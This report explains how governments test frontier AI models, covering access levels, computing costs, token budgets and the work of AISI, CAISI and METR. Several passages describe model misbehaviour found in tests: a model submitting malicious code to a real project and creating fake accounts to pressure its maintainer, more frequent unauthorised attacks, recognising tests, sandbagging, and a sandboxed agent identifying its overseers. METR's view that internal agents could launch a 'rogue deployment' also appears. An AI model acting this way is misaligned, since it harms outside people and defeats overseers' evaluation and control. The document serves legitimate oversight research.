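# Computing power, national laboratories and model access for government testing of frontier AI

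## What governments need to test frontier AI models themselves

In government testing of frontier AI, a public body, or someone working for it, examines what the most capable general-purpose AI models can do, how they behave, and how well their safeguards work. Britain and the United States each founded an institute for this work in 2023, and both now test some models before public release. The European Union relies more on law and has a regulator that oversees the companies. Private developers train almost all frontier models, so a government that wants to check their claims must first get access to the models.

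### Models, weights and safeguards

A frontier model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which thousands of specialised chips (GPUs) process an enormous amount of text and other data and gradually adjust the weights until the model answers well. Anyone with the weights and enough GPUs can run the model or change it by training it further. Most leading developers therefore keep the weights to themselves and sell access to the model through an API, a connection over which a customer sends text to the developer's computers and receives the model's reply. Developers usually charge by the token, which is about three quarters of an English word.

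Some developers publish their weights instead. A government can test an open-weight model on its own machines without asking anyone, but these models are some months behind the best closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. A government that tested only open-weight models would often discover a dangerous ability months after paying customers of closed models got access to it.

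Developers also add safeguards to a model. They train it to refuse certain requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, and run filters that block dangerous questions and answers. A refusal is poor evidence of what a model can do, since a persistent user may get round it and a thief who has stolen the weights can train it away. Developers therefore often give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency that houses CAISI. Even then, testers have to use better prompts, software tools, repeated attempts or extra training to bring out the most the model can do, a process called elicitation.

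### Why a developer's own report may not be enough

Developers test their own models and publish the results, sometimes at great length. The British government explained why it wanted more in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). Most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that sold them, with no common standard of quality, and governments and other outsiders could not verify the findings.

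The department's second reason, which would hold even if every developer were scrupulous, was that some tests require secret information. To judge whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work, the tester has to know what does work, and states are reluctant to give companies that knowledge to improve their tests. The department concluded that only governments could run evaluations involving national security.

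Governments can test a model only if they know it exists. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the worst case, in which a company trains and releases a catastrophically dangerous model that officials never knew existed. This case supports reporting duties at least as much as testing, and the paper includes mandatory reporting and whistleblower protection among its minimum demands.

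Private evaluators could do much of this testing, but they too need the developer's permission. In November 2026 the British MP Liam Byrne complained to the Prime Minister that Anthropic had redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report (Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). A state has more bargaining power than a small non-profit, but whether it has enough depends on the law and on what the developer wants from the state.

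A government test does not certify that a model is safe. The department said in 2023 that its institute would not declare any system "safe" or take responsibility for release decisions, and it warned that evaluations might not find the limits of what a model can do.

### What one test takes

In 2026, for example, AISI tested whether Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could break into a simulated company network. The task, called The Last Ones, had 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control. In ten attempts, the model completed an average of 22 steps and finished all 32 three times, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. It did better when AISI allowed it more computing power. AISI stressed that it had given the model explicit instructions and access to the network, so the result measures what the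 model can do when someone directs it at a target.

Take away any one ingredient and the test fails, though not always in the same way.

Governments need access to a model to test it. In the second half of 2026, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* says the report came up in the House of Commons.

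If the tester reaches the model through an API, the developer's GPUs run the model and the tester needs computers only for the simulated network. If the tester holds the weights, it needs GPUs as well. A test with too little computing power still runs but produces a lower score, and a minister may conclude from it that the model is less capable than it is.

A *testbed* is the prepared environment in which the model works, here a practice network called a cyber range. Without one, testers would have to use real networks, and attacking those without the owner's permission is a crime.

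Governments need staff who can build a network in which 32 steps follow from one another, give the model suitable tools, and read the logs closely enough to tell whether the model failed or the test broke.

Money pays for everything else governments need for testing, and it may also help them get access to models. An Australian MP argued in Pearls and Irritations' *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that AISI got an early look at Mythos because it was well funded. Australia, whose institute had $30 million over four years, did not get that chance, and the MP doubted that it could have contributed much anyway. The MP was asking for a bigger budget, so the causal claim deserves some caution, but it is plausible that developers give earlier access to people who can tell them something useful.

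### The public bodies and their roles

Few of the public bodies in this field do the same job, and most have no power to compel a developer to do anything.

| Body | Where it sits | Tests models? | Regulates developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Yes, before and after release | No |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US Commerce Department, within NIST | Yes, before and after release | No |
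| National Security Agency (NSA) | US Department of War | Yes, for hacking ability, in secret | No |
| AI Office | European Commission | Can do so to enforce the law | Yes, under the EU AI Act |
| DOE laboratories | US Department of Energy | As partners of other agencies | No |
| AI Research Resource (AIRR) | UK public supercomputers | No, supplies computing | No |
| National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | US research programme | No, supplies computing, data and models to researchers | No |

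AISI is a research organisation with more than 100 technical staff. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers, among other things, how models compare with PhD-level experts on laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology, and whether they could copy themselves from one computer to another without help. Other bodies are responsible for regulation in Britain. When a member of the House of Lords asked in October 2025 whether AISI would gain binding powers, the minister answered that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

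CAISI is the American counterpart and the government's main point of contact for the industry. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST says that specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The NSA took up this work later. It is an intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects classified networks, so it knows a great deal about breaking into computers.

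The DOE laboratories own some of the largest computers in the country, and those that design nuclear weapons have knowledge that no developer has. But the laboratories bought those computers for their own work. Lawrence Livermore's new Lynx cluster, which MeriTalk reported on in June 2026, is for nuclear security simulations and similar tasks. Anyone wanting to test a language model on such a machine would have to fit the tests around that work.

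### From a monitoring proposal to national security testing

The idea that governments should measure AI systems themselves predates ChatGPT. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had no steady supply of information about it, and that occasionally convening a panel of experts was too slow. They wanted governments to measure AI systems continuously and keep the core of the work in-house, so that the measurements would fit policy needs and the public sector would gain people who understood the technology. One precedent they cited was a 2019 NIST study that examined more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found marked differences in accuracy between demographic groups.

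They also predicted that if governments did nothing, the gap in knowledge between companies and the state would widen, unpleasant surprises would lead to hurried laws, and industry would fund measurement schemes that suited its commercial interests.

In a footnote to their proposal, Whittlestone and Clark imagined that governments would analyse what any customer could buy, and said expressly that they were not advocating privileged access to companies' internal property. Governments would need staff and money for this, but nobody's permission. They came to depend on developers' consent when they moved to testing unreleased models with the safeguards off.

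Britain moved first, announcing a taskforce with £100 million in funding in April 2023. At the start, the taskforce also aimed to build national capability in large models. The leading companies promised it priority access to their systems. That November the government hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The United States established its own institute under NIST the same month, according to Longterm Wiki's *Australian AI Safety Institute*.

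The British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. The British minister Peter Kyle announced in February that the UK institute would become the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the American institute became CAISI in June. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new British name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In 2023 the department had also listed societal impacts, including bias and effects on democracy, among the institute's four testing priorities. The change was mostly one of emphasis, since AISI still studies how models influence people's views.

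In 2026 US government testing of AI models moved towards the intelligence services. CAISI signed new testing agreements with three developers in May. In June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that gave the NSA a leading role in classified tests of hacking ability and ruled out compulsory licences for new models. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described the pause as part of a fight inside the White House over who reviews models and how much the public sees. Senator Ted Budd welcomed the NSA's expertise but wrote to the administration asking it to let CAISI continue its work and publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

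The White House settled the details of its voluntary cyber tests by 3 August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Later that month, a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but DiMolfetta (2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*) could not learn from the agency's deputy director which companies were taking part. The White House did not publish the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

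Such secrecy is hard to avoid when a test contains real attack methods, but it weakens one of the original arguments for government testing. The British department had promised "publicly accountable evaluations" because outsiders could not verify what companies found, and they cannot verify classified results either.

Britain took a more public approach that autumn. On 29 November, AISI wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence showed they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham had the letter published the next day. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) set out his call for independent experts to be able to check how developers manage their risks. It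 also offered developers AISI's help with evaluation, which they remained free to decline.

### Public budgets beside private ones

The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. CAISI has much less. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives its funding as $11.0 million, with a request to Congress for $28.0 million in fiscal 2027. IFP, a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million for fiscal 2026 because it includes part of a government loan. It estimates that even a minimal version of the centre would need $26 million a year for staff, computing and programmes. By that estimate, CAISI's funding has been below the minimum, and the requested increase would put it only $2 million above. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to establish the centre in law, thinks it needs close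 to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

Developers can spare much larger sums. In October 2026 the British government announced an additional £120 million for AISI. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) records that, in the same package, OpenAI and Anthropic offered a new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models. The companies set the price of those credits, so the real cost to them may be well below £200 million, but at face value the offer is about three times what AISI receives in a year.

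## Choosing how much access to a model a test needs

Before a government can budget for a test, its testers have to decide how much access to request from the developer. This can range from the connection that every customer gets to the model's weights, its training records and interviews with staff. Deeper access lets testers answer more questions, but the developer has more to lose if something leaks. Testers with too little access risk false negatives, which are results that miss an ability the model has.

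### The argument over API access

Researchers argued for deeper access in 2023 and 2024. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured access for third-party research on frontier AI models*, proposed giving outsiders "minimal sufficient access", meaning enough to do the research and no more, through channels that the developer controls. A tester might then run a training job or read some of the model's internal signals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) listed what outside scrutiny would require, including the right to train the model further and access to its internal signals, earlier versions of it, and facts about its training data and computing power.

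Testers usually get black-box access, meaning they can only send inputs and read outputs, and they can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs that users might send. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued that this makes black-box methods unreliable for finding jailbreaks (inputs that get round the safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). White-box access, which includes access to the model's internals, gives testers many more methods. Casper and colleagues answered the objection that it also makes theft easier by suggesting that developers could keep the weights on their own servers, have testers work on site and bind them by contract.

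*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box tests work on any model, carry fewer risks, and show how the system would behave in practice. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when a tester needs more. Much of the disagreement depends on what the tester wants to know. Black-box access suits questions about ordinary use, but national security testers usually care about the worst a skilled, hostile user could do with a model, and for that purpose Casper and colleagues' argument for more access is stronger.

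*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three levels of access, based on a survey of published test reports, standards and research on open-weight models. At the lowest level, testers get black-box access and minimal information about the model. The middle level also lets them train the model further, see its output probabilities and learn more about how the developer runs and tests it. At the highest level, testers see everything inside the model and get full internal test reports. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer the middle level today. Because they relied on public documents, they may have missed access that companies grant in private.

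### Testing through an API

Testing through an API with the safeguards on shows what an ordinary user can get from the model. This access is right for testing the safeguards, since an attacker would face the same refusals and filters. Once a model is on sale, the developer reveals almost nothing more by giving testers this access. But when the model refuses a request, the tester can't see what it could have done, and limits on how fast a customer can send requests may leave too few results to be statistically reliable.

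With the safeguards reduced or removed, testers can use the same connection to measure the model's underlying capabilities. They can also switch the filters on and off to measure how much protection the filters add. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and CAISI several versions of their filters to test, along with information on the filters' design and known weaknesses.

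Giving testers a model without its safeguards is a larger risk for the developer, because a malicious tester could use the model to plan a real attack, and a leaked list of its weaknesses would help other attackers. Even with this access, a model that fails at a task may only have needed a better prompt.

### Reasoning text and output probabilities

Many models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. A tester who can read the raw reasoning can often see whether the model misunderstood the task, decided to refuse, or tried and got it wrong. Only the last of these is evidence that the model can't do the task. But the text may leave out part of what produced the answer, so reasoning that shows no problem is weak evidence that there isn't one. Developers also have a commercial reason to hide the raw reasoning, because competitors could train their own models on it.

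Output probabilities help with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous response once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is roughly 0.90. But a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. By multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens, a tester can calculate the chance of one particular response without waiting for it to appear:

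P(response) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

The method measures the probability of only one exact wording, and a dangerous answer might be worded in thousands of ways. If the model reasons at length first, the probability of the answer also depends on the reasoning it happened to write, so the tester has to average over many runs. Probabilities still make results less noisy, and Charnock and colleagues suggest using them to partly make up for the lack of time when a developer can give testers only a short period.

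A model's scores for possible next tokens can also reveal part of its design. The model computes these scores from a much smaller set of internal numbers, and someone who collects enough scores can work out how large that set is.

### Further training, weights and activations

If customers can train a model further, or a thief might steal its weights and do so, testers need to know what the model could do after that training, which they cannot learn from prompts alone. In October 2026, AISI published a study of open-weight AI models of proteins whose developers had tried to make them safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. AISI found the filtering effective, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training on a smaller set of examples). A tester who could only query the models would have seen that the filtering worked, but not that fine-tuning might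 undo it.

If a model does well on a test after the tester trains it on virology papers, the training may have brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. A new ability still matters if an attacker could afford the same training, but it is weaker evidence of what the model can do as sold. The main danger for the developer is that the tester's training data and methods could leak and show others how to remove the model's safeguards.

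Activations are the numbers that pass through a model while it works. A tester who can read them can train a *probe*, a small program that looks for patterns linked to behaviour such as deception. The tester can also alter the activations to see how the model's behaviour changes. Gradients show how a small change inside the model or in its input would affect the output. A tester with access to them can search systematically for a successful attack instead of guessing at prompts. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments from 2025 in which attacks of this kind exposed harmful abilities that prompting had missed entirely.

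Those experiments used open models. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had used white-box access to test a closed one. There is good reason to expect the methods to work on closed models too, but nobody had shown by then how much they would add to a government test of a leading commercial model.

Developers have most reason to fear giving testers access to a model's internals and weights. Activations and gradients could help someone reconstruct parts of the model, and a stolen copy of the weights would give the thief the whole product. A tester can do much of the work through an interface that exposes the internals while the weights stay with the developer. Holding the weights gives the government more independence, because the developer cannot watch the test or change the model halfway through, but the government must then guard them.

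### When a model recognises a test

Deeper access matters more if models behave differently when they recognise a test. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, a British evaluator, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The model had low rates of deception in testing, but Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because it recognised the tests.

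The same doubt applies to tests of more dangerous behaviour. During an AISI hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI also looks for such unauthorised attacks in simulations, and in September it reported that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, carried them out more often than earlier OpenAI models. If a later model attacked less often in the same simulations, the attack rate alone would not show whether the model had really improved or had only become better at recognising tests.

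The test environment can reveal who is running the test. In April 2026 AISI described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw inside a *sandbox*, a closed-off computing environment meant to contain it. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI had to remove identifying details from its own systems, since more access to the model would not have prevented this.

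Access can still help a tester find out whether a model's recognition of a test affected the result. Raw reasoning text shows when the model mentions that it might be in a test. Activations may reveal some cases where it recognises the test without mentioning it, and a tester who can alter them could try to suppress that signal and rerun the test. Testers can also compare the results with records from real use, which show how the model behaved when it wasn't being tested. None of these checks is conclusive, and deliberate underperformance, which researchers call *sandbagging*, is even harder to detect. AISI has tried ten methods of detecting it in a single exercise.

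### Company records and METR's assessment of Anthropic

Some of the questions that matter most to governments are about the company as much as the model, such as whether the company has its own AI agents under control and how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. Testers need training records, data on how staff use the models, and interviews to answer these questions.

Companies can release such information in limited amounts. OpenAI once assured METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates frontier models, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. Anthropic went further in March 2026, when METR reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

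METR also ran a pilot in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models, gave it access to their raw reasoning, and told it how staff used and monitored AI. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make it very hard to shut down. Testing the models alone could not have settled this, because the answer depended partly on how well the companies monitored their agents.

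That autumn, METR assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, relying far more heavily on records. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up.

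Using internal data that included benchmark scores for unreleased models, METR estimated the rate of improvement at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier Anthropic document had put it at about 1.7. He writes that a reader looking only at public models could still argue that there had been one sudden jump and no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models made that argument harder to maintain. But METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, so the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 means little by itself.

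The private version of Anthropic's risk report also differed from the public one. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). After reading the private version and other internal data, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

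Interviews and staff surveys were weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher can write code much faster and still have to wait for the same training run to finish. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for relying on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse.

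Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still say that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table describing what it had seen but could not discuss. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

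The House of Commons committee chaired by Liam Byrne asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing a recipe for faster AI development could be dangerous. It is a weaker reason for refusing to let a public body read the material confidentially, if that body could protect it. A government tester with similar access would face the same difficulty unless its agreement settled in advance what it could publish and what it could show to ministers or Parliament.

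### Matching the access to the question

METR based its November findings on records and interviews, and neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself. But a tester who has a model's weights may know nothing about how the company uses the model. Governments should therefore decide what question they want answered and request the access it requires, rather than assume that a higher level of access includes everything the lower levels provide.

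Testers also need enough time to use the access they get. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Charnock and colleagues note. In a week, testers can run tests they already have, but they can rarely build new ones, repair those that break or make sense of a large set of internal documents. But over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one it gave testers.

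The table gives the least access that could produce a useful answer to each question, assuming the tester has enough time.

| Question | Least access needed | What may stay uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| What can an ordinary user get the model to do? | API with safeguards on | Rare failures and attacks nobody has tried |
| How much protection do the filters add? | API on which the tester can switch the filters on and off | Whether new attacks would get through |
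| How capable is the model without its safeguards? | API with safeguards removed | Whether better prompts or tools would bring out more |
| Did the model fail, refuse or suspect a test? | Raw reasoning text | Anything the model did not write down |
| How likely is one specific, rare response? | Output probabilities | The same content in other words |
| What could a customer or thief train the model to do? | Right to train it further | What an attacker with better data could achieve |
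| Does the model have a backdoor or a hidden ability? | Activations and gradients, through an interface or with the weights | Whether the search missed something |
| Did the developer train the model on dangerous material? | Training records | What the model learned from it |
| Could the company's own AI agents escape its control? | Internal models with raw reasoning, and records of use and monitoring | How agents would behave in situations nobody has seen |
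| How much is AI speeding up the company's research? | Internal benchmark scores, training data and staff interviews | How much of the speed-up has other causes |

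## Estimating the computing power, staff and money for one test

Testers can work out what a test will cost once they know what access they need. They pay for tokens if the developer runs the model, or for GPUs if they run it themselves. They also need staff to build the test and read the results, and in a test of ordinary size the staff cost more than the computing.

### Paying by the token

For a test through an API, the estimate is a multiplication:

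cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Suppose a test has 50 tasks and the model attempts each one 10 times, with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt. That makes 500 attempts and at most 5 billion tokens. At $10 per million tokens, the bill is at most $50,000.

Developers charge less for text the model reads (input) than for text it writes (output). Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Its predecessor cost $10 and $50.

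Most tests of dangerous abilities now use agents, models that work in many steps with tools such as a command line. A model keeps no memory between steps, so the testers' software sends it the whole history of the attempt each time. An agent with a history of 100,000 tokens reaches a limit of 10 million tokens in about 100 steps, and nearly all of those tokens are text it has read before. Developers can keep the processed history in a cache and charge much less for reading it again. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists cached reads for Fable 5.2 at $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal input price.

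Suppose that at each of 100 steps the model rereads 94,000 tokens, takes in 4,000 new ones and writes 2,000. One attempt then costs:

| Tokens in one attempt | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4 million read from the cache | $0.20 | $1.88 |
| 0.4 million new input, saved to the cache | $10.00 | $4.00 |
| 0.2 million output | $40.00 | $8.00 |
| 10 million in total | | $13.88 |

All 500 attempts cost $6,940, about a seventh of the first estimate. Without the cache, they would cost $43,200. The same test on GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $7,880, because OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same input and output prices but $0.40 for cached text. Output makes up 2% of the tokens in this example but more than half of the bill, so a model that writes more output can cost much more than one that writes less, even if both use the same total number of tokens.

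Discounts and surcharges depend on the kind of test. Anthropic halves its prices for customers who send requests in a batch and wait for the answers. That suits a list of exam questions but not an agent, whose next step depends on the result of the last one. Anthropic also charges double for a mode that is up to 2.5 times faster, which may be worth paying for when testers have access to a model for less than a week. Processing that stays in the United States costs 10% more.

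Prices change often, so costs from different years are hard to compare. *AstaBench* (2025), a set of tests for AI research assistants, deals with this by recording the tokens each model used and converting them to dollars with one fixed price list.

### Running the model on one's own GPUs

A government that runs the model itself first needs machines with enough memory for the weights:

memory = parameters × bytes per parameter

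A model with one trillion parameters, or weights, fills 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. Nvidia's H100, a common GPU for this work, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone takes 13 GPUs (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). At two bytes per parameter, it takes 25.

Cloud companies usually rent these GPUs in servers of eight, so the testers would rent two servers, with 16 GPUs and 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. The 280 gigabytes left over serve as working memory. According to a guide to hosting language models from ESIIL, an environmental data science centre in Colorado, long conversations need extra memory for the *key-value cache*, which stores the results of processing the text so far. The cache's size depends on the model's design. If it takes 0.1 megabytes per token, a session of 100,000 tokens needs 10 gigabytes, so the two servers can hold at most 28 sessions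 at once.

The newer H200 GPU has 141 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them can hold the same model with room for 12 parallel sessions. CoreWeave, a cloud company, charges almost the same for eight H200s ($65.12 an hour) as for eight H100s ($64.56), so testers who can accept fewer parallel sessions can halve their rental costs.

Next comes throughput, the amount of work the GPUs can do in an hour. A model needs about 2 FLOP (one multiplication and one addition) per active parameter for each token. "Active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. If 50 billion of the trillion are active, each token takes 100 billion FLOP, and 5 billion tokens take 5 × 10²⁰. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at best, and real workloads get much less out of it. At 20% of that speed:

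5 × 10²⁰ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million GPU-seconds, or about 694 GPU-hours

This assumes that the GPUs process earlier tokens again at each step. If they keep the key-value cache between steps, they process only the 300 million new tokens, and the same formula gives 42 GPU-hours. That figure is too low because a model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the GPUs have to fetch weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic.

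Testers should therefore check the estimate against how fast the model generates tokens. At 30 tokens per second, the 200,000 output tokens in one attempt take nearly two hours. With 28 attempts running at once, all 500 take about 33 hours, or 530 GPU-hours on 16 GPUs. Waiting for the agent's tools adds to this time.

AWS charges $5.19 an hour for an H100 in the United States and $4.72 in London, according to its *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, and CoreWeave charges $8.07. The 530 GPU-hours would cost between $2,500 and $4,300, which is less than the API would. But the testers also pay for idle GPUs, so the cost depends much more on how long they rent the machines than on how many FLOP the test needs. If they hold the 16 GPUs for two weeks while they install the model, fix the software and repeat failed runs, they pay for 5,376 GPU-hours, or about $27,900 at the American AWS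 price.

These prices can rise as well as fall. Amazon raised its GPU prices in July 2026, the Miami Herald reported. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracked 75 providers and found that the median price of the newest generation of GPUs rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. The mix of chips and providers changed over that time, so part of the increase may reflect better hardware.

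### What published tests have cost

Few testers publish their costs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) give one of the most detailed accounts in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. They ran nine models on nine sets of tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. The average cost of running one model on one set ranged from $13 for data analysis to more than $450 for web browsing. They left Claude Opus 4.1 out of the web browsing tasks because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

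Some of the variation came from the *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its prompts and tools. On the web browsing tasks, one combination of model and scaffold cost $171 and another $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) used much of the same data and put the median cost of testing one agent on eight sets of tasks at about $800.

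Government tests of AI hacking use far more tokens per attempt. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with a limit of 50 million tokens. The average attempt cost about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI, limited its agents to 1,000 steps. It paid less than $1 for an average attempt at an easy task, up to $20 for most harder ones and nearly $100 for a few.

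These costs are surprisingly low, since an attempt that used all 50 million tokens would cost $500 at $10 per million. If AISI's most expensive attempt used them all, AISI paid at most $1.20 per million, close to the $1.39 in the worked example above. Kapoor and colleagues logged about 2.5 billion tokens and paid roughly $16 per million. Caching and the choice of models probably explain most of the difference. Because effective prices differ more than tenfold, testers should run a few tasks and check the bill before budgeting for the rest.

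### How scores change with the token limit

The token limit affects the result as well as the cost, because a model that runs out of tokens before finishing a task gets the same score as one that could never have finished it.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues measured the effect at AISI in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). They gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 much higher limits than usual on five public tests. Each model attempted every task five times with feedback on whether its answers were right and five times without it. When a session grew too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the older part with a summary written by the model.

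| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

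The gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics result rests on only 12 problems. The small gains in software also depend on which token limit is treated as usual. For TerminalBench, McFadyen and colleagues found limits in use from about 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens and compared their results with the highest, so evaluators using limits at the low end would miss larger gains.

Hacking tasks showed a clearer pattern. On a set of 71 tasks, all ten models AISI tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. AISI and Irregular had earlier found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. The limit is 25 times as high, so each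 doubling adds an average of about 5.4 points.

A low token limit can also distort the trend between models. AISI measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which the model succeeds 80% of the time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best models had a horizon of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the trend over the past year looked about 60% steeper at the higher limit. A government that kept the same low limit for years to keep its results comparable would underestimate how fast hacking ability was growing.

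Testers can choose a token limit in advance based on how long the task would take a person. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that a person could do in a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a company network, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI has found this relationship only in hacking and software tasks, with a lot of variation around the average.

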